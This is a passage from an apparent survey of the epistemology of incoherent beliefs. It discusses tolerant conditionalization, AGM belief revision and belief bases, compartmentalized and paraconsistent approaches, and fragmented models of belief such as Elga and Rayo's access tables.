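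De Bona and Staffel allow for other measures and link some of them to accuracy. They call a plan stable if the agent could keep it while moving to coherent starting credences that are more accurate whatever happens. By the Brier score, Jane's plan is stable because she can move from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three exclusive possibilities to about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133 and keep her planned credence of 0.5. Clara's plan is not stable, because any coherent credences that fit it give A-and-B at most 0.3, and these are less accurate than her current ones if A-and-B is true.

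Agents can become more incoherent by planning to follow their own conditional credences. If Clara has a conditional credence of 0.3 in A given B and plans accordingly, her plan adds 0.13 to her incoherence, while a plan of 4/9 would add nothing. The problem can arise even when the conditional credence obeys the ratio formula. If an agent has 0.4 in A-and-B, 0.4 in not-A-and-B, 0.9 in B and 0.2 in not-B, the formula gives 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, but only a plan of 1/2 has zero plan incoherence. The credences in the two parts of B sum to 0.8, which is also 1 minus the credence in not-B, so the credence of 0.9 in B conflicts with the other three.

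### Can a coin toss make an agent less rational?

De Bona and Staffel assume that being less incoherent is better. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* challenges this with a principle that Babic calls comparative consistency. The principle is that if one agent is less incoherent than another, and both update properly on the same evidence, the first should not end up more incoherent. Otherwise our judgement of their rationality would depend on facts outside their control.

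In Babic's example, Eve and Finn have opinions about a coin's unknown chance θ of landing tails. Each agent's opinion is a curve over the values of θ from 0 to 1, and the area under a coherent agent's curve is 1. Eve's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has infinite area. Finn's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has area π, so he is less incoherent than Eve. They toss the coin once and multiply their curves by θ if it lands tails or by 1 − θ if it lands heads. The table adds Gwen, who is not in Babic's example and starts with a coherent flat curve.

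| Area under the curve | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Finn | 3.14 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Gwen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Finn is still less incoherent than Eve if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, Eve is perfectly coherent and Finn is not, so their order is reversed.

The reversal depends on leaving out the last step of conditionalization, which is to divide the new curve by the area under it. Babic omits this renormalising step on purpose, because it would erase the incoherence he wants to track. But if Gwen skipped the step too, a single toss would make her incoherent, and after heads she would rank below Eve. Babic replies that coherent agents are free to renormalise, since nobody needs to rank them by degree of incoherence. Yet the area under Gwen's curve shrinks only because she gave the result a probability of one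 half, which is not a fault. The areas under Eve's and Finn's new curves reflect both this effect and their original incoherence.

If everyone renormalises, Finn becomes coherent after either result. Eve becomes coherent after heads, but after tails her area is still infinite, so dividing by it cannot make her coherent. Finn is therefore never less coherent than Eve. Some luck remains, since the coin decides whether Eve can become coherent. Babic concludes that the important question is whether a curve can be renormalised, and that it matters little how far its area is from 1.

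The objection does not depend on infinite areas. Suppose a coin's chance of landing tails is either 0.9 or 0.1. One agent has credences of 0.9 and 0.3 in these hypotheses, which total 1.2, and another has credences of 0.5 and 0.6, which total 1.1. If they update without renormalising, their totals after tails are 0.84 and 0.51, so the first agent goes from being the more incoherent of the two to the less incoherent. After heads the totals are 0.36 and 0.59, and the first agent is still more incoherent. If they renormalise, both agents become coherent whichever way the coin lands.

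So preferring less incoherence conflicts with updating without renormalising. Babic takes this as a reason to doubt the preference, while De Bona and Staffel start from that preference and argue for a different updating rule. An agent that follows tolerant conditionalization ends up coherent whatever it learns. Its plan incoherence is also fixed before the coin lands and covers the plans for both results, so the toss can't change the verdict. Babic ends by asking for a non-Bayesian rule for incoherent agents, which narrows his disagreement with De Bona and Staffel.

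De Bona and Staffel's position is more convincing for agents like Jane and Clara. Babic accepts that an agent draws the same inferences about the coin with or without renormalising, so it is unclear what the extra area represents. His argument is stronger for curves like Eve's. Statisticians often start from curves with infinite area, and whether the area is infinite can depend on how they describe the problem. For example, a flat curve over the logarithm of the coin's odds becomes 1/(θ(1 − θ)) over its chances. De Bona and Staffel define their measure for finite lists of credences between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to curves like Eve's.

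### Repairing the source of an error

De Bona and Staffel do not regard tolerant conditionalization as a strict requirement. It suits agents that do not know why they are incoherent and so have reason to change their degrees of belief as little as possible. They concede that an agent that discovers the source of its incoherence should correct that error, even if doing so breaks the rule.

This concession is a large one. Suppose Clara has known for years that antibiotics help with only three in ten infections of this kind, but she neglected this and split her credence evenly out of habit. When she realises her mistake and corrects it, her credences are 0.27 in A-and-B, 0.63 in not-A-and-B, and the same 0.9 and 0.1 as before. The Manhattan distance from her old credences is 0.36, although she could have become coherent by moving only 0.1. Her plan of 0.3 is now the right one, even though its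 plan incoherence, measured from her old credences, is still 0.13. Jane has the same old credences but no such memory, so she should stay with 0.5.

How to update therefore depends on the cause of the incoherence as well as on the numbers. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, distinguish two ways to treat incoherent answers. In the internal approach, the analyst assumes that the person has coherent underlying credences that get distorted when someone asks about them. The analyst then estimates those credences, much as a surveyor reconciles measured angles and distances that don't quite fit together. This is an approximate-Bayesian model, and it works well if the errors have no consistent direction. It would do badly with Clara, because smoothing would not turn two credences of 0.4 into 0.27 and 0.63. In the external approach, an observer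 with coherent credences treats the answers as evidence, and could correct for Clara's tendency to ignore base rates if they knew about it.

Conflict among an agent's beliefs is a sign that something is wrong, but it may not reveal what. In 2011 physicists measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected an error because the result conflicted with established theory, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable. But after Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1913, other physicists played down better measurements that disagreed with his inaccurate value. Trpin and Justin use both cases to motivate a simulation in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*. Some of their simulated agents accept all evidence, while others reject any that would make their beliefs fit together less well. Rejecting such evidence made beliefs more accurate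 when much of the evidence was random error, but less accurate when there was little error or when the evidence was systematically biased.

### When two bodies of belief clash

In the earlier example, a person's credence in rain is 0.9 at work and 0.3 at home, and the researcher recorded 0.9 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. If we treat these two answers as the credences of a single mind, tolerant conditionalization permits a move to any credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.9, even before new evidence arrives, because all of these are equally close to the recorded credences by Manhattan distance. The rule therefore does not narrow the disagreement at all. Using Euclidean distance instead gives 0.6, which is not the person's credence at work or at home.

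If both answers are noisy reports of one opinion, 0.6 is a sensible estimate. But if the person's credences at work come from this morning's forecast and those at home from last week's, the person should drop the home credences and keep 0.9. Deriving this recommendation requires a model that includes which credences belong together and where they came from, information that a single set of credences plus noise leaves out.

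Sometimes both sources deserve some weight. Lindley and colleagues point out that, formally, it makes no difference whether two estimates of the chance of an energy crisis come from two experts or from one person using two methods. Methods for combining the opinions of different people can therefore be applied inside a divided mind, but the result may depend on when the combining happens. Suppose the person sees dark clouds, and thinks both at work and at home that such clouds are three times as probable if it is going to rain. Giving the two bodies of belief equal weight, the credence in rain becomes:

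| | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Order makes no difference to the geometric average, which is one argument for it. Pettigrew also gives an argument for the arithmetic average: if coherent people combine their credences in any other way, there is some alternative that each of them expects to be more accurate. He considers whether the cause of the incoherence could settle such choices of method. For example, perhaps an agent that formed its credences separately should keep them separate for as long as possible. He finds this unconvincing, because the separation caused the incoherence, but accepts that other causes might give better reasons.

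If the person never needs both bodies of belief at once, they may not need to be combined. Each is coherent, so ordinary conditionalization works within each, and the 0.6 of incoherence that the researcher recorded cannot be used to work out how either should change. When a decision requires both, the first step is to check whether one of them rests on an old forecast.

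## How can a contradictory set of beliefs be revised?

Small adjustments can make credences coherent, but an agent either holds an outright belief or does not. In the earlier example, the person with three conflicting beliefs about the date of a meeting must drop at least one to become consistent. Logicians have studied such changes since the 1980s, mostly with a theory that works only if the agent starts out consistent.

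### The AGM theory

The theory takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K that already contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of A, then K = Cn(K). The agent can change K in three ways:

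- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, giving Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

Revision combines the other two operations. The agent first gives up not-p and then adds p, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

There are usually several ways to contract. AGM considers the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A selection function picks the best of these, and the agent keeps whatever the chosen subsets have in common. Revisions built this way are exactly those that satisfy six postulates. Two of them require K * p to be closed under logic and to be the same for logically equivalent inputs. The other four are:

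- Success: K * p contains p.
- Inclusion: K * p contains nothing that is not in K + p.
- Vacuity: if K does not contain ¬p, then K * p = K + p.
- Consistency: K * p is consistent if p is.

Suppose K contains a contradiction. Since a contradiction entails everything, K is the set of all sentences, as is the belief set of any other agent with contradictory beliefs. The postulates barely restrict how K is revised by p. K + p is again the set of all sentences, so inclusion rules nothing out, and vacuity does not apply. The agent may move to any consistent belief set that contains p, whatever it believed before.

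A defender of AGM could store the missing information in the selection function. The theory already lets two agents with the same belief set have different selection functions, and so give up different beliefs. But if both agents believe everything, the selection functions would have to record what each of them originally believed, and the belief set would contribute nothing to the revision.

Another defence is that the case never arises. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, points out that we can think of an agent as starting with only tautologies and revising from there. If it refuses to believe outright contradictions, it will always be consistent. This is true of an agent that notices every consequence of its beliefs, but the person with the meeting did not. Isaac Levi reads a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, which can be more than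 they actually believe. On that reading, anyone with contradictory beliefs is committed to everything. That may be a fair criticism of them, but it does not help them repair their beliefs.

### Belief bases

A belief base is a finite list of the beliefs an agent holds explicitly, without all their consequences. The bases {p, ¬p, q} and {p, ¬p, ¬q} both imply every sentence, but they are different lists. If p is the claim that the meeting is on Tuesday and q that it is in the library, an agent with the first base should still go to the library once it has decided which day the meeting is.

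Bases also record which beliefs depend on which. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The two bases have the same logical consequences. When Abe and Bob learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

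Closure causes problems even for consistent agents. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she had a child. Under AGM, the person then believes again that she had both a son and a daughter. The original belief set contained "if she had a child, she had a son", which follows from "she had a son", and contraction leaves that conditional in place. In general, removing a belief and adding it again restores all the original beliefs, a property called recovery. A base that lists only the son and the daughter avoids the problem because it contains no such conditional. The encyclopedia's July 2026 revision still describes finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without recovery as an open issue.

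### Cutting out a contradiction

Suppose the person with the meeting has this base:

1. The meeting is on Tuesday.
2. Tuesday is the 4th.
3. The meeting is on the 5th and no other day.
4. The agenda is due the day before the meeting.
5. The agenda is due on the 3rd.
6. The meeting is in the library.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed kernel contraction, a method for repairing such a base. A kernel for p is a set of beliefs in the base that implies p and has no smaller subset that does. To stop believing p, the agent gives up at least one belief from every kernel for p. To remove inconsistency, the agent gives up at least one belief from every kernel for a contradiction. These kernels are the minimal inconsistent subsets of the base. Hansson calls this operation consolidation.

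Here there are two minimal inconsistent subsets, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. Dropping any one belief from either subset makes the rest of that subset consistent. Belief 6 is in neither, so the agent can keep it. The agent can drop belief 3, which resolves both inconsistencies, or drop one of beliefs 1 and 2 together with one of beliefs 4 and 5. This gives five repairs that drop no belief unnecessarily.

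Cutting belief 3 loses the least. But if it came from an email this morning that moved the meeting, the agent should keep it and cut beliefs 1 and 5, which were correct for the old date. The remaining beliefs then imply that the agenda is due on the 4th. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how much they contribute to inquiry, so that laws of nature, for example, usually outrank single facts, but someone still has to supply the ranking. As with Clara's credences, the right repair depends on how the error arose. An agent that doesn't know how it arose might keep only belief 6, which all five repairs keep.

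Kernel contraction also lets the agent drop beliefs unnecessarily. The agent could cut belief 1 from the first subset and belief 3 from the second, although cutting belief 3 alone would have been enough. AGM's method of contraction, applied to the base, prevents this. It permits the agent to drop a belief only if restoring it, perhaps after restoring other beliefs that cause no conflict, would bring the contradiction back. Kernel contraction may describe people more accurately, since someone who deals with conflicts one at a time could easily make the unnecessary cut.

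Consolidation can also handle news from a doubtful source. In Hansson's semi-revision, the agent adds the news to its base and then consolidates, which may remove the news itself. This would not work with belief sets. If one person hears something that contradicts their beliefs about the weather, and another hears something that contradicts their beliefs about Vienna, adding the news would leave both believing every sentence. Any rule for consolidating that set would give them the same beliefs.

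A less obvious drawback of repairing a base is that the agent must remove every contradiction before it can properly accept a new claim, even an unrelated one. Suppose the agent still has contradictory beliefs about the date when it reads that the library closes at six. To revise by this claim, it must first make sure that its base does not imply the opposite. But an inconsistent base implies everything, including that the library does not close at six. The agent must therefore remove every contradiction first, and if it has ten unrelated pairs of contradictory beliefs, it must choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal repairs.

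### Separating subjects

Parikh's work offers a way to limit the damage, though he began with a problem for consistent agents. When new information conflicts with an agent's beliefs, the six AGM postulates allow the agent to discard all its old beliefs and keep only the new information and its consequences. A parent who learns they were wrong about where their children are could therefore drop every belief about an upcoming election in India.

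Parikh's remedy is to divide the agent's language by subject. A division splits a belief set if the whole set follows from separate beliefs, each of which uses the vocabulary of only one part. For example, Cn(P, Q or R, S) splits into parts about {P}, {Q, R} and {S}. Parikh proves that every belief set in a finite language has exactly one finest splitting, a result that Kourousias and Makinson (2007), in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, extend to infinite languages. He then adds a postulate. If K = Cn(A, B), where A and the news C belong to one part of the language and B to another, then

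K * C = (Cn(A) * C) + B

In the example, learning that P and Q are both false affects the beliefs about {P} and {Q, R}, but the agent must keep S.

Parikh applies this only to consistent belief sets. Parsia (2009), in *Topic-Sensitive Belief Revision*, extends the idea to inconsistent ones by sorting the beliefs in a base into the smallest groups that share no vocabulary with each other. In the meeting base, beliefs 1 to 5 about dates form one group and belief 6 about the place forms another. The contradiction affects only the first group, so the agent can still use belief 6 and can learn when the library closes. But it cannot say when the meeting is, because its beliefs about dates imply every possible answer.

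Splitting can also save work. Checking the consistency of beliefs built from 30 atomic sentences by brute force means testing up to 2³⁰ combinations of truth and falsity, or about 1.1 billion. If the atomic sentences fall into three unrelated groups of ten, there are at most 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations to test.

These benefits depend on the subjects really being separate. Suppose the agent also believes:

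7. If the meeting is on the 6th, it is not in the library.

This sentence uses vocabulary from both groups, so they merge, and the contradiction about dates now affects the place as well. Parsia concedes that common sense may be so interconnected that its finest splitting puts everything in a single group.

### Overlapping compartments

Chopra and Parikh (1999), in *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*, divide the agent's language into parts that may overlap. The beliefs in each part are consistent, but they may conflict with the beliefs in other parts. To answer a question, the agent pools the beliefs from every part that shares vocabulary with the question and applies classical logic. The answer can be yes, no, don't know, or contradictory.

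The answer can depend heavily on how the beliefs are divided. Parsia shows this with four beliefs, which we can interpret as follows:

- H: today is a holiday.
- H → C: if today is a holiday, the office is closed.
- C → ¬A: if the office is closed, Ann is not there.
- A: Ann is there.

Now ask whether the office is closed:

| Compartments | Pooled for this question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C → ¬A} and {H, H → C} | Both | Contradictory |
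| {A}, {C → ¬A} and {H, H → C} | {C → ¬A} and {H, H → C} | Yes |
| {A}, {C → ¬A}, {H} and {H → C} | {C → ¬A} and {H → C} | Don't know |

Larger compartments are more likely to bring conflicting beliefs together, and smaller ones may separate beliefs the agent needs for an inference. With the middle division, the agent will also answer yes if asked whether Ann is at the office. It runs into the contradiction only if asked about both at once. This seems a realistic picture of how someone could live with inconsistent beliefs, but the beliefs themselves give no reason to choose this division over the others.

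Parsia objects that the model can make a harmful contradiction look harmless. In one of Chopra and Parikh's examples, an airline takes 110 reservations for a flight with 100 seats. If the airline keeps each customer's reservation in a separate compartment, it can tell any customer that they have a seat. Parsia replies that the airline should simply believe that it has overbooked the flight. The model also cannot represent a single self-contradictory belief, since every compartment must be consistent.

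Chopra and Parikh describe two ways to revise. In non-merging revision, the agent revises each compartment separately, using only what follows from the news in that compartment's own vocabulary. Suppose it believes in one compartment that Ann is at the office and in another that the office is closed, and it then learns that Ann is never there when the office is closed. Nothing follows from this about Ann alone or about the office alone, so both compartments stay as they were and the agent does not retain the news. In merging revision, the agent first pools the two compartments into one, then accepts the news and gives up at least one of the old beliefs. Parsia notes that Chopra and Parikh do not discuss what to do if the pooled beliefs already contradict each other. Consolidation would be a natural choice, but the agent would then have to give up beliefs that it could keep while the compartments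 were separate.

### Consulting only what is relevant

Another option is to keep one base but use only part of it at a time. *Local Change* (Wassermann and Hansson, 1999) defines a form of consequence that uses only the part of the base relevant to the question. In a later version of their theory that Parsia discusses, the relevant beliefs are those in any consistent kernel for the claim or its negation.

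Belief 6 implies that the meeting is in the library. The contradictory set {1, 2, 3} implies this too, but only because it implies everything, so the agent ignores that set. Belief 7 would matter only if the agent had a consistent reason to think that the meeting was on the 6th, and it has none. The relevant part is therefore belief 6 alone. Local change keeps the place separate from the dates even though belief 7 mentions both.

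All five beliefs are relevant to the claim that the meeting is on the 4th. Beliefs 1 and 2 imply it, as do beliefs 4 and 5, while belief 3 implies that it is false. The agent therefore faces the same choice as before about which beliefs to cut, but only when someone raises the question of the date. *Local Diagnosis* (Wassermann 2000) uses the same strategy to find faults in a system, first isolating the part of the system's description that is relevant to a given observation.

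Parsia's main complaint is that local change does not divide the agent's beliefs into topics, since the relevant part is fixed only once there is a question. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to organise a large database by subject, but it may be an advantage for a model of an agent, because nobody has to decide in advance where the boundaries lie. The result still depends on how the agent's beliefs are written down. If beliefs 3 and 6 were one sentence, "the meeting is in the library on the 5th", the agent could not give up the date without also giving up the place.

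### Changing the logic

The methods so far keep classical logic and restrict where the agent applies it. One can instead adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In Graham Priest's logic LP, a sentence can be true, false or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true or both whenever all its premises are. If p is both true and false, then ¬p is also both. If q is only false, it therefore does not follow from p and ¬p.

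With such a logic, a belief set can be closed and contradictory without containing every sentence. This would satisfy Tanaka's *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change* (2005), which treats closure as a necessary feature of any logic of belief change and so objects to belief bases. However, some ordinary inferences fail. The same values for p and q make "p or q" and ¬p at least true, but not q. So in LP, someone who believes that the meeting is on the 4th or the 5th, and that it is not on the 4th, cannot conclude that it is on the 5th, even if all their beliefs are consistent.

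Revision also needs new rules in LP, where every sentence can be both true and false. If beliefs count as consistent whenever they can all be true together, even if some are also false, then every set of beliefs is consistent. An agent that gave up old beliefs only when they were inconsistent with a new one would then never give up anything. Logicians have therefore adapted the AGM postulates, including the definition of expansion, so that revision still removes beliefs when it should and agrees with AGM in ordinary cases.

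Some paraconsistent logics instead restrict the step from two beliefs to their conjunction. An agent can then believe p and believe ¬p without believing "p and ¬p". Parsia, following the logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, reads this as a way to combine several belief sets, each of which must be consistent. On this reading, changing the logic amounts to dividing the agent's beliefs into compartments.

### One stock of beliefs or several?

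Consolidation fits a model in which the agent has a single set of beliefs, some of them mistaken. Local change fits the same model, but the agent consults only part of the set at a time. By contrast, Chopra and Parikh's compartments, like the fragments that guide a person at work and at home, exist before anyone asks a question and can survive a revision.

Either model will often fit a list of someone's beliefs, so it helps to look at how those beliefs change. Suppose someone believes that Ann is at the office and that the office is closed, and we tell them that she is never there when it is closed. If they have a single stock of beliefs and repair it, they will give up one of the two beliefs, which should then stop affecting anything they say or do. If they have standing compartments and revise them separately, they will keep both beliefs and fail to take in this simple news. If they merge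 the compartments when they revise, they will then behave like someone with a single stock, at least about Ann and the office.

It is sometimes better to leave an inconsistency unrepaired. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives the example of someone who picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture but will never weld anything, and so has no reason to spend time sorting them out. In other cases both beliefs are useful. We think of a table as solid and also as mostly empty space, and a scientist may need both ideas. Johnston argues that it is generally better to draw on inconsistent beliefs than to make all of them consistent or to use only a consistent subset at a time.

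This counts against both strict compartments and complete repair. If the scientist needs both ideas to solve one problem, separate compartments will not help, and combining the ideas under classical logic will make every answer follow. Local change does better when the conflict lies outside the question at hand. If the question is about the conflict, as with the date of the meeting, the agent still has to find out which belief is wrong or reason with a weaker logic.

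## Can one mind hold several consistent sets of beliefs?

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs put the street and the railroad at least 50 degrees apart, so the three cannot all be true.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes how such a person might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. To get from one to the other, he always sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving. In each place he acts on a consistent picture of the town. The street and the tracks both run east–west in one picture and north–south in the other.

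Lewis explained that his body of beliefs was fragmented: "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." This describes him better than a single contradictory set of beliefs would. It is hard to say how someone who always thought Princeton was geometrically impossible would act, but they would presumably hesitate or choose directions at random, and Lewis did neither. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas, with each fragment as one map. Both of Lewis's maps show the street and the tracks as parallel, so that belief guides him whichever map he is using, but each of his other two beliefs is on only one map. These maps cover the same subject and differ in when Lewis uses them, unlike Chopra and Parikh's compartments, which differ in vocabulary.

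### Stalnaker's proposal

Robert Stalnaker came to the idea of fragmented belief through a different problem: his model of belief makes people logically omniscient, which they aren't. The model represents a belief by the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If P entails Q, Q is true in every world where P is true, so anyone who believes P also believes Q. A mathematical truth holds in every world, so the model implies that everyone believes it.

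Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, explain that Stalnaker's solution begins with language. Someone who seems not to know a theorem fails to know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. Even someone who believes all necessary truths can lack this knowledge, because the words might have meant something else. But this is not enough, since a student may know that the axioms of a logical system express truths and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. It follows that every theorem of the system expresses a truth, so the student should still know all the theorems.

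Stalnaker therefore allows one person to have several belief states, which guide different kinds of action. The student might have information about the axioms in one state and about the rules in another, and would learn a theorem only by putting the two together.

### Why one credence function is not enough

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) builds a decision theory on this idea. In its opening example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is clearly permissible. But on the standard theory, a coherent agent is already certain of every logical truth, including the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

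The simplest remedy is to let Watson's credences be incoherent, so that he can doubt the right answer. However, he could then be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is clearly irrational. The theory would also need a way to choose between descriptions of the same act. For someone playing the piano with the left hand, "use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" refer to the same finger, but an incoherent agent might give them different expected utilities.

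What we want is a rule that makes Watson respect the obvious entailments without making him respect all of them. A credence function q respects the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). Elga and Rayo show that there is no such rule for a single credence function. Take a long proof in which each sentence obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). Someone with credence 0.95 in the first line must have at least that much in the last, even if nobody could see the connection without the proof.

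### The access table

Two people are working on a crossword and need a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other would use the word correctly in an essay, and would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. She has the information she needs but can't access it when solving the crossword.

Elga and Rayo represent her by an access table, which pairs each kind of choice situation with its own coherent credence function:

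| Choice situation | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Under their choice rule, an agent in situation c should maximise expected utility using P_c, the credence function in the row for c. If the table has only one row, this is the standard theory. Suppose that a correct answer wins £10 and a wrong one costs £2. If the solver's credence in the word is 0.99, writing it in is worth 0.99 × £10 − 0.01 × £2 = £9.88. If the credence is 0.05, writing it in is worth −£1.40, so the solver should leave the squares blank.

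For Elga and Rayo, what someone believes depends on how the whole table disposes them to behave. The stuck solver behaves in most respects like someone who knows the word, so a low credence in one row does not mean that she disbelieves the claim. If it did, she would be confident both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't.

In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"* (2021), Egan points out a kind of mistake that the choice rule misses. Someone who has promised to collect the children from school forgets and keeps working. Given what he has in mind, working may well maximise expected utility. But he should have had the promise in mind, and the rule evaluates his choice only after a row has become active.

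### Respecting the obvious steps

Each row is coherent but can still leave out a logical truth, because the possible worlds include some in which the word "and" works differently. For example, a row may give credence to a world in which "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is not. This explanation is close to Stalnaker's.

Elga and Rayo then require the logical words to work normally on the sentences the agent has in mind. For any two such sentences A and B, the row must satisfy:

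- P(not A) = 1 − P(A);
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B);
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B).

This is called local coherence. Suppose someone has in mind "it is sunny" and "it is windy and raining", but is not separately attending to "it is raining". They must be at least as confident of "it is windy and raining" as of "it is sunny and it is windy and raining". But they need not yet be at least as confident of "it is raining" as of "it is windy and raining".

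This avoids the problem with long proofs. A competent agent respects each step of a proof in the rows where the relevant sentences are in mind, but there may be no row where all the steps are in mind together. So the logician Gottlob Frege could understand his own system, and see each obvious consequence when he considered it, without noticing that the system was contradictory until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a letter.

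Even local coherence is a demanding standard. In an example by Sinan Dogramaci, someone about to draw a card is considering whether it will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. Their credences are 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart and 1/52 in the ace of hearts, so to be locally coherent, their credence in "an ace or a heart" must be exactly 16/52. Elga and Rayo agree that a realistic standard would be messier. Egan objects that they have replaced a test that everyone fails with an easier one that everyone he knows still fails. He suggests grading agents instead of passing or failing them, which could be done by measuring how far each row is from local coherence.

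### Watson thinks it over

Moriarty now has an associate offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and returns £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at once. In Elga and Rayo's simplest model, he starts by treating every sentence, however complex, as if a separate fair coin toss decided whether it was true. His credence in Moriarty's sentence is then 0.5, and the bet seems worth 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45.

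He decides to think first. Each time he attends to new sentences, he gains information about how the logical words apply to them, and every row of his access table conditionalizes on it. Elga and Rayo spell out the first two steps below, and the rest follow the same pattern:

| Watson attends to | What every row now includes |
|---|---|
| "S" and "not W" | "S and not W" is true exactly when both parts are |
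| "S and not W" and "S" | The left half of the sentence is true exactly when S is |
| "S" and "W" | "W and S" and "S and W" are true exactly when both parts are |
| "W and S" | "Not (W and S)" is true unless S and W are both true |
| "S and W" and "W" | "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is |
| The two parts of the right half | The right half is true exactly when W is true and S is not |
| The left half and the right half | The whole sentence would need S to be both true and not true |

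In this model his credence in the whole sentence stays at 0.5 until the last step and then drops to zero. The bet is now worth −£5, so he declines it.

Elga and Rayo treat choosing what to think about next like any other choice. If Watson bets straight away, he expects to gain £45. If he works out the answer and bets only if the sentence is true, he expects 0.5 × £95 = £47.50, so thinking is worthwhile if the effort costs him less than £2.50. This calculation also takes effort, as would deciding whether to do it, and Elga and Rayo accept that at some point an agent must simply pick something.

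### Can a fragment contain a general rule?

Bjerring and Tang object that dividing a mind does not prevent omniscience within each part. Suppose that, in one fragment, a student knows that certain sentences express truths, and also knows that if "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B". In every world compatible with that fragment, the sentences express truths and the rule holds, so every sentence that can be derived by applying the rule repeatedly also expresses a truth. The student therefore knows that all these conclusions express truths, including those that would take thousands of steps to prove.

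A defender of fragments could insist that the premises and the rule are never in the same fragment, but then nothing would guarantee that people could make even the simplest inference. The defender could instead say that the student knows the rule only as it applies to particular sentences, which is all that local coherence requires. Bjerring and Tang reply that first-year logic students do learn such rules in their general form, and that denying them this knowledge just to save the model seems arbitrary. They also ask why "B and (A and B)" should not count as being in mind when the agent is attending to all its parts.

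Watson's case still shows that local coherence falls short of omniscience, but the objection reveals a gap in the model. A row that included the rule in its general form would immediately include everything the rule can prove. Perhaps knowing a rule is a skill, a readiness to apply it to whatever comes to mind. Bjerring and Tang answer that students could have both the skill and the general knowledge. The problem arises because the model represents information as sets of possible worlds, which are closed under logic. Fragments that were lists of explicit beliefs, like belief bases, would avoid it, but we would then need another account of what makes each fragment coherent.

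### When a single credence function will do

According to Elga and Rayo, Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring have developed an alternative without fragments, in which the agent has a single credence function and the theory restricts how that function may change over time. On a view like this, Watson could count as competent because of what he would accept after a little thought, even if his current credences don't reflect some obvious entailments.

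Tolerating small errors might also help. The argument about long proofs assumes that the agent respects each step exactly. If credence may drop by 0.01 at each step, it can fall from 0.95 to zero over a proof of 95 steps. A single credence function can therefore come close to respecting every obvious entailment without coming close to omniscience. But such an agent could be slightly more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

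These proposals work well for Watson, whose difficulty is that thinking takes time. They work less well for Lewis, whose picture of Princeton changed when he boarded the train and changed back when he returned, without any new evidence or reasoning. They work even less well for Stalnaker's chess player, whom Egan calls Ron. Ron plays brilliantly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their games, and no single set of beliefs explains both his play and his advice.

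Some apparent conflicts between beliefs can be resolved without assuming that the mind is fragmented. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, discusses Anna, a historian who believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that at least one must be false. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. Lai argues that Anna's case does not show a conflict between rationality and consistency. If her beliefs are fragmented, the requirement that they all be consistent does not apply to her. If they are unified, she has every claim and all her evidence in mind, so she has no good reason to believe that any of the claims is false.

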